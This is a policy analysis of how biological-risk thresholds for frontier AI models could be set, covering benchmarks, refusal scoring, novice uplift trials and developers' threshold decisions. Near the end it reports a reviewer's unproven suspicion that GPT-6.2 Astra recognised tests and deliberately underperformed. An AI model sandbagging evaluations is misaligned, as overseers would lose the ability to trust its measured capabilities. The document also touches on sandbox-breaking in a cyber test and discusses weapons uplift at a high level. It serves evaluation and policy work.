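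After the testers took steps to reduce refusals, the model refused only about 8% of the prompts. Its 942 usable answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. About 88% of them met the lower of two thresholds for accuracy, but only 10% met it for accuracy, completeness and danger together. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk.

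That conclusion depends heavily on how the ratings are combined. Counting every answer that was either dangerous or both accurate and complete raises the 10% to 48%. The paper's breakdown by stage of attack gives 76% to 94% for a measure of the same name, which is inconsistent with the 48% because an overall figure cannot be lower than all of its parts. The prompts may well be closer to a real threat than the VCT's, but the scoring scheme is not yet settled enough to trigger disclosure.

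Ackerman and colleagues withheld the model's name because publicising how rarely it refused could have pointed would-be attackers to it. The pilot therefore cannot show how the models of 2026 perform. Their decision also shows why a threshold might require a report to officials but not to the public.

### One number from many tests

For its Bio Capabilities Index, SecureBio runs every model under the same configuration and combines the scores using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability. The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, which describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The expected score is then

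1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the observed scores at once.

This method does not require every model to take the same tests. If an old model took an easy test and a moderate one, and a new model took the moderate test and a hard one, the shared test makes it possible to place both models on one scale. An agency could therefore retire a saturated benchmark and keep using the same scale.

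But the units have no meaning outside the index. The calculation doesn't link any value of C to a person making a pathogen, so someone would have to choose the cutoff on other grounds. A single number can also hide the pattern that worried Ackerman and colleagues, in which a model is mediocre overall but very good at the one step an attacker is missing.

### What refusals do to a score

Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, refused nothing on ABC-Bench and scored 0.39 on the screening task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every attempt at that task, so it scores zero if refusals count as failures, but it beat the older model on the robot program by 1.00 to 0.51. Refusals like these explain why some newer models score below their predecessors on the Bio Capabilities Index. According to SecureBio, the index has still risen over successive generations, even with refusals counted against the models.

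Leaving refused attempts out of the average removes this distortion but introduces another, because each model is then scored only on the questions it answered. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test about dangerous pathogens, but it answered fewer than a tenth of the questions. If it refused the hardest ones, its average reflects only its performance on easier questions. On the test of rare knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered and refused about 16%. Counting those refusals as wrong lowers its score to about 48%, which moves it from ahead of GPT-5.5 to behind it.

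A response can also contain both a refusal and the answer. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task, offered a harmless alternative and then supplied much of what the original task required. In one planning task, every run included a refusal, but the model still earned points. A tester who discards all such runs will miss some of the help a user could get from the model.

Testing with safeguards off is the obvious remedy, but it requires more than disabling the external filters that screen biology requests, because a model can also learn to refuse during training. Those filters were off during SecureBio's tests, yet GPT-5.5 still refused, wholly or in part, in 23% of its attempts at the screening task. To measure its full capability, testers would need a version without the refusal training, which only the developer can supply for a closed model. Refusal rates can also depend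 on how testers access a model. *RefusalBench*, a comparison of 19 leading models in May 2026, found that they refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of identical biology prompts. It attributes the high rates for Anthropic's models mainly to the service through which testers accessed them.

A capability threshold should therefore use scores measured with both the filters and the trained refusals removed, and safeguards should be measured separately. If an agency accepted scores with safeguards on, a developer could stay below the threshold by adding refusals that users might later bypass. Open-weight models often refuse less to begin with. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious closed models refused nearly all of the dangerous prompts, while even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimates that open-weight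 models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability.

### Knowledge and laboratory skill

When a reader asked SecureBio how a higher index score would make a non-expert more dangerous, they raised the main objection to all of these tests. The VCT, for example, tests only whether a model can explain why a cell culture died, which is different from keeping one alive. SecureBio accepts much of this objection, and cautions in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that ABC-Bench covers only a small part of what an attacker would need and does not show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop.

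One experiment tested whether success on a computer carries over to physical laboratory work. In June 2025, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real robot to join pieces of DNA using a standard commercial kit. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions and photographs of the equipment, told it where the ingredients were, and passed back any error messages. All three runs produced the right DNA. The model succeeded more often with the real robot than in simulation, probably because in simulation it often didn't check its own work, whereas with the real robot the assistant kept returning error messages until the program ran.

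A computer-based score can therefore understate what a model and a person achieve together. But this step was routine, the kit was designed to make it easy, and the robot did the handling that a novice is most likely to get wrong. The result is weak evidence about tasks such as growing a virus, where much of the difficulty is in the handling.

Defenders reply that the tests work as an early warning. A model that cannot tell why an experiment failed probably cannot guide a novice through one, so a low score is reassuring, provided that testers have removed the model's refusals and obtained its best performance. Reed and colleagues note that a score below expert level can serve as a natural point for ruling out risk. A high score does not offer this reassurance, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous either.

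This reply is sound but limited, because the leading models had already given that warning by early 2025, when o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. Further high scores give no new warning about the next model. Nobody knows how long to expect between models outscoring experts on questions and models helping a novice produce something, and only trials with people can begin to measure that gap. The question sets remain useful for models that have not yet reached expert level, particularly small and open-weight ones. For other models, a high score justifies running a more expensive trial but is a weak basis for designating the model as dangerous.

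### What developers report about their tests

How much weight an outsider can give a score depends on what the developer publishes about the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies and drew up a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria, and they ask a developer to state, among other things:

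- which threat the test bears on, and what result would establish or rule out a dangerous capability;
- how many questions it has, what form they take and how the answers are graded, with an example;
- which version of the model took it, with which safeguards, prompting and tools;
- how the model scored, how uncertain the score is, and how human experts did;
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind.

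Some of these details could help an attacker, so the developer can instead give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough account of a bad test.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report. But the best-documented test in Google's report at least partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for the best-documented test in OpenAI's report and 11 of 23 for the one in Anthropic's.

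None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They lacked example questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. The last omission matters most here because a disclosure threshold is such a condition. Anthropic published a pass mark for each benchmark but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower rating.

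The o3 report shows how much a test's answer format can matter. OpenAI used an early version of the VCT in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio later required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A threshold of 50% on the VCT would have caught both models in the first format and neither in the second, and only the second showed that o3 had improved.

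Even Reed and colleagues could not fully avoid the problem when comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with virologists. They set the model's score on the easier format beside human scores on the harder one, which makes the model look better by comparison. They think reporting has become more detailed over time, and three reports from one season are too few to judge current practice. An agency could avoid much of this reconstruction if the threshold itself specified the answer format and how to score refusals.

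### Specialised biological models

The benchmarks described so far require a model that can read instructions and write an answer. Biological design models instead take in protein structures or genetic sequences and propose new ones. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the security non-profit NTI, reports that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released one such model, RFdiffusion3, in December 2025, and that it does what previously took several specialised models. Because these models cannot answer the VCT's questions, a threshold set on the VCT, or on an index built from similar tests, would not cover them, however powerful their designs became.

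General-purpose models can operate these tools, however, and SecureBio also tests this ability with ABLE. Its nine tasks cover the stages of a protein design project, from planning and choosing a tool to running it and picking the best results. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models in the runs it did not refuse, but it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. ABLE also uses other biological models to predict whether a submitted design would work, so a good score on a design means only that the prediction is promising.

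A threshold for general-purpose models could detect what a model can do with design tools if testers supply the latest ones. The test result would go out of date as soon as somebody released a better tool, even though the model had not changed. The threshold would also miss a trained biologist who runs the design tool without the model's help.

Skilled users deserve more attention than current thresholds give them. Three of SecureBio's biologists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. They judged that its refusals probably limited how much it helped novices, but that it might still help experienced people, partly by guiding their use of design tools. But the threshold that the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed on concerns help to non-experts.

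Section 3 of the executive order would also fit these models poorly. The framework under it reportedly covers only closed-source, state-of-the-art models, so it has no obvious place for a university institute that publishes a protein design tool. Design models would need their own threshold, based on what they can design. Testers could check harmless designs in a laboratory, but not dangerous ones.

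## Evidence from trials with people

An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group a model, set both groups the same task and compare how many succeed.

### How an uplift trial works

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't, for instance by being more persistent. With random assignment and large enough groups, a sizeable difference in success probably comes from the model. Anthropic has run several trials of this kind, and it lets the group without the model use the internet because that is the most easily accessible alternative to AI.

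The participants and the task limit what a trial can show. Novices are the right participants for testing the Frontier Model Forum's threshold, but trials with them reveal little about how much a model helps a trained biologist. The task can be to write a plan or to make a physical product. Making a product tests more of what a real user would need, because participants have to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice themselves. It still falls well short of an attack, because researchers use harmless materials and supply a working laboratory.

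### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices in a biology laboratory. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

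The first group could use and switch between any current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the external safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before learning which group they were in. Nobody in either group could ask another person for technical help.

Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three stand in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They could make as many attempts as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. Scientists assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from.

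Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
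| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%). With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher rate.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who had attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, which was a significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the greater chance that at least one would show a difference by luck. The model group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

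Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the three core tasks together (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect.

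The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A few able participants can therefore put their group ahead at every step. Overall, the results suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices a little, mainly by helping them start tasks and get further through them.

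### What the trial could have detected

The power of a trial is the chance that it will find a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without a model and p₂ the rate with one. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. With 6.6% as the rate for the internet alone, the formula gives these group sizes:

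| Effect of the model | Success rate with a model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles success | 13.2% | about 320 |
| Triples success | 19.8% | about 100 |
| Multiplies success by four | 26.4% | about 50 |
| Multiplies success by five | 33.0% | about 30 |

The trial had fewer than a quarter of the people it needed to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which tests only for a benefit and so needs fewer people, but even that would have required about 250 per group. They calculated that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

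Based on simulations that drew on pilot work, the team expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide, but the tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than the team had expected.

After a trial, the confidence interval is a better guide than statistical power to which effects remain plausible. Novices with models succeeded at the core sequence 0.79 times as often as those without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Models could therefore have more than doubled novices' success or cut it by three quarters, but a fivefold increase is hard to reconcile with the data. The trial is weak evidence that models gave no help, but fairly good evidence that they did not transform what novices could do in eight weeks.

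Many specialists had expected a bigger effect. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, with medians of 30% and 40%.

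After seeing the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the model group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. The median estimate for that case was 0.7%. These are guesses about a rare event, but they suggest that a fivefold gain in laboratory success would increase the risk less than fivefold. Anyone setting a threshold based on laboratory uplift would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

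### Why written plans and laboratory results diverge

Trials that assess written work have found much larger effects. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a comparison in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

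Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the chance of success by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.2, or a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. The effect is still large, and AISI's interval is well above 1.

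Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports a similar pattern on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

One reason for the gap is that a good plan removes only one of the obstacles. UK AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. AISI has confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols work, but a beginner may still fail at a protocol that trained people can carry out. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants also had to succeed at three tasks in a row. Someone with an independent 50% chance at each would complete all three only one time in eight.

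Novices also struggle to tell good advice from bad. For the DNA task, models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have caught the errors before ordering.

Many participants also used the models less effectively than they could have. Zhang found that models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture may be more useful than a beginner's description of it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold and move things.

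But manual skill cannot be the whole explanation. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which the team had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Far fewer people in either group assembled DNA, although much of that work is choosing the right pieces and materials on a computer. 2026 models score far above human experts on the DNA design task in ABC-Bench. If novices can use that improvement, a repeat of the trial could find more uplift at the step where the earlier models failed.

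UK AISI has some evidence that models help with laboratory work. In its internal studies, novices with a model were able to succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. But more determined people may both consult a model more and work harder at the experiment. In the cell-growing task, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded.

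### Developers' trials and newer models

Few developers had described any trial with people by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven companies, listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Epoch AI mentions an earlier trial for Meta's Llama 3, which was also text-based.

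A two-day trial can fit into a release schedule, but with groups of ten, chance can greatly affect the results, and outsiders cannot easily interpret the scores. Epoch AI noticed that for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a score of 25% for the internet group and appeared to set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. On an ordinary percentage scale, the group with the model would have had to score 125%. The threshold might make sense on another scale, but Anthropic had published neither the range of possible scores nor the grading rubric.

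Anthropic ran two further trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the company's report on the model, reports that mean scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview in an agentic setup. It also reports that people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview apparently led to better protocols, but the average one still contained several critical failures.

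These were tests of written work, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size with models from 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed. It adds that the size of the effect may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Hong and colleagues' trial cannot show whether this is so because it deliberately excluded people with experience.

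A trial with experts would be harder to run than one with novices. One of the organisers of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), explains that teams of experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define than success at a standard task, and the work needs closer oversight. But a person with some training may need much less help to become dangerous, so testing only novices could reveal the problem late.

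### Trials and the 30-day window

The laboratory trial could not have fitted into the 30-day access window under the executive order. Its 39 sessions took eight weeks, and on the same timetable only about 21 would have fitted into 30 days. METR reports that the whole project took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the sessions, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session.

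Hacking trials can also take months, even though they need no cells or reagents. AISI commissioned one to measure how much models help less skilled attackers, which its tests of models working alone had not shown. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026.

Money is a smaller obstacle. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. It estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, the set of tests that includes ProtocolQA, cost $2.9 million. A trial with 320 people per group would cost about $8 million if every expense grew in proportion, and probably less, since METR says most of the costs are fixed. A government could afford that, but it would still need a team able to run the trial. The United States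 already has some experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that compared novices with and without an AI model.

An agency could prepare the laboratory and recruit people in advance, then start as soon as a developer submitted a model. That would remove most of the set-up time, but not the weeks that novices need to learn and fail. The agency could shorten the trial by testing a single task, but it would then again be unclear what the result means for the whole sequence. Participants would also have little time to learn to use a new model well, so the trial might underestimate what people could do with it a few months later.

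Even a faster version of the laboratory trial would not show which model to designate, because participants could choose among products from three companies, and new ones arrived during the study. That design was sensible for measuring what a novice could do with the AI available in mid-2025, but a trial to support a rule about individual models would need a separate group for each. METR says that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place, which is true if everyone shares the models. But a trial that compared three models with the internet would need around 1,300 people to detect a doubling from each.

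Trials are therefore too slow to be the threshold test for each new model, and are better suited to checking whether faster tests measure what matters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes developers using uplift studies to check their assumptions about which skills hold an attacker back. METR proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and using the results to validate the benchmarks that developers can run on every model in between.

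To set a disclosure threshold, an agency could also run the standard benchmarks on the models used in each trial. If a model produced clear uplift in the laboratory, the agency could set the notification score at or slightly below that model's benchmark score. A new model could then be tested within days, and if it reached the notification score, its developer would notify the government without waiting for another trial.

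METR makes its proposal conditional on developers being able to reverse a release to a meaningful degree. If a later trial finds more uplift than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model but not on an open-weight one. For open-weight models, the agency would have to set the notification score more cautiously or complete a trial before release.

The existing laboratory trial supplies only part of the calibration. Participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a score at that level does not by itself imply a large gain for novices. But no published laboratory trial has yet found a large gain, so an agency has no measured point at which to set the score. To make the next trial more useful, its organisers could keep one of the mid-2025 models for comparison, give each newer model its own group, and include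 some people with laboratory experience.

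## Evidence from developers' own threshold decisions

In May 2025 Anthropic began treating a new model as if it had crossed a biological threshold, and OpenAI did the same in July. These were precautionary determinations, made because the companies could not rule the danger out, though neither had shown that its model was dangerous. Both acted without waiting for a laboratory trial to find a large effect.

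### How the companies word their thresholds

A developer's threshold is usually a sentence or two in its safety policy describing what a model would enable someone to do. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' thresholds as of May 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its two levels in that comparison, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, with CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a page of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives the fuller wording of CB-1. Anthropic explains both new levels in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model's release.

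| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum consensus | People with limited scientific expertise | Obtain, produce or deploy biological threats |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
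| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or have the model complete the whole production of a regulated or novel one |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced teams that lack rare expertise | Develop novel chemical or biological weapons |

The Forum's threshold, High and CB-1 are close in substance. All three rely on words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which leave each developer to decide how much help is too much. The Forum acknowledges this weakness. If a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, two companies could apply the same threshold and disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

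Developers can also disagree about the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's older CBRN-3 threshold used the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend. Amazon and Meta compared their models with whatever was currently available. Against a moving baseline, ten successive small improvements could each look insignificant but together make a large difference. A fixed baseline avoids that problem, but a new model's measured effect then includes help that older models already give to anyone who asks. The largest laboratory trial compared models with the internet of 2025, so it did not test OpenAI's definition exactly.

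The Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence because a single evaluation will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### The first declarations

Anthropic's policy in 2025 tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards. The third, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers uplift trials, questioning by experts, virology tasks and tests of evading DNA screening, among other evaluations. The company could not rule out uplift at this level, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, which it called a "precautionary and provisional action".

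OpenAI's High rating in biology is for models that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The first to receive it was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer to carry out tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it decided to treat the reasoning model as High too. In an explanation preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that logs changes to companies' documents, OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition but chose to be cautious.

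Shortly after the Opus 4 decision, Epoch AI examined eight developers' biological evaluations. It found that they were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but it judged Anthropic's precaution largely justified. The two judgements are consistent because the models' high scores did not settle whether the risk was real. Sceptics had pointed out that an attacker also needs hands-on skill and a laboratory. Epoch accepted this as a reason to doubt the risk, but not to dismiss it.

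That summer's laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit for novices, so the companies may well have acted earlier than they needed to. I still think their decisions were reasonable given what they knew, because a mistaken precaution results in some refused questions and extra security work.

"Cannot rule out" is harder to defend as a government's trigger, because whether it is met depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. A company with poor tests can rule out very little, and one that runs no tests never has to decide whether it can. Epoch found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had evaluated their models for biological risk.

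### Anthropic's line between known and novel weapons

During 2026, Anthropic's uncertainty shifted from the threshold for known weapons to the higher one for novel weapons. *CB Threat Models* records CB-1 as "likely crossed" for Claude Mythos Preview in April, partly because the model gave specific information that saved even experts substantial time. That reason is a slightly odd fit, since CB-1 is about non-experts.

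In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

Under the company's 2025 wording, that last statement might have been enough to put the model over the threshold. CBRN-4 covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, including by speeding up existing processes. CB-2 applies if a model can functionally replace rare experts, which sounds like a higher bar. The comparison is inexact, since a well-resourced actor need not be a state and "significantly" may mean less than "substantially". Still, outsiders cannot assume that "not crossed" means the same thing in both years.

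The burden of proof seems to have shifted too. In 2025 Anthropic treated a threshold as crossed because it could not clearly rule that out. In 2026 it admitted doubts about CB-2 but treated the threshold as uncrossed. The doubts may have been smaller, or the company may want firmer evidence before it declares the more serious threshold crossed. Readers can't tell from the two statements how much doubt triggers the precautionary rule.

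Anthropic nevertheless acted on its worry about capable attackers. Its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5, the public version of the same model, with almost all biology queries blocked, and cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These safeguards went well beyond the concern about novices in CB-1, even though the official finding on CB-2 remained negative.

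Anthropic reached the same two findings for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Mythos 5.1 in September, though it held the September judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, stresses that the decision depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

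The November decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows what the human evaluations look like. Teams that included specialists worked with the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the system card:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.
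- In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task impossible within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario.
- No report, for this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature of only shallow relevance.

The model apparently saved experts a great deal of time on work that was still not very feasible. Both time measures rely on people's estimates of what would have happened without the model, which are less reliable than data from a comparison group. Still, the combination of large time savings and low feasibility makes the negative finding plausible. Mowshowitz agrees with the finding, but asks what higher number would have changed Anthropic's conclusion and doubts that the method will identify a dangerous model in advance.

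Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, which is possible if most of the blocks it removed were mistaken. Either way, the safeguards became less restrictive while the threshold findings stayed the same, so the findings are a poor guide to what users can get.

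### OpenAI's numbers for High

OpenAI has come closer than it did in 2025 to putting numbers on a biological threshold. On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved life-science organisations. The two models share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but GPT-Rosalind-6 refuses fewer requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on a test of biological-risk knowledge, compared with 63.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

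OpenAI's indicative mark for High on the risk-knowledge test is 80%. Because refusals might hide what the model knows, the company also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The model scored 85.0% this way and would not have passed without the adjustment. With it, the model passed three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High rating. The four are probably the risk-knowledge test and the tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and virology listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

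An agency could borrow this method, and its generous treatment of refusals is sensible for a precautionary threshold. The agency would have to state in advance how many of the tests a model must pass. OpenAI cautions that the tests measure particular abilities and are not a full examination of a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

The results for the next release were harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate sets of biological tests for the High and Critical thresholds, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose a little on the Critical tests. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, but two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the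 model recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed on them. This would explain part of the disagreement, but he has not shown that it happened.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed results and no distinct step change. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but scored lower on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. With all its biological safeguards removed, it scored 69.8% on evading DNA screening, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor.

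SecureBio received access on 26 October and four days later reported preliminary findings that included a serious problem. With the external filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests in the screening test, whereas previous checkpoints had refused them all. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before launch. The assessment took 18 days, so an outside biological assessment can fit within the order's 30-day access window, at least when the evaluator has its tests ready and the developer supplies a version without safeguards.

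### From High to Critical in hacking

OpenAI's cyber decisions in 2026 began with similar doubt but ended in a firmer finding. OpenAI had treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in both cyber and biology, and had found that their hacking ability had improved meaningfully but was still below Critical, its top level. In August, OpenAI announced that, based on early test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as the approach the company had taken to biology in 2025. The assessment was preliminary, and while testing continued, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

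In September OpenAI declared that the model had reached Critical. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

*OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox.

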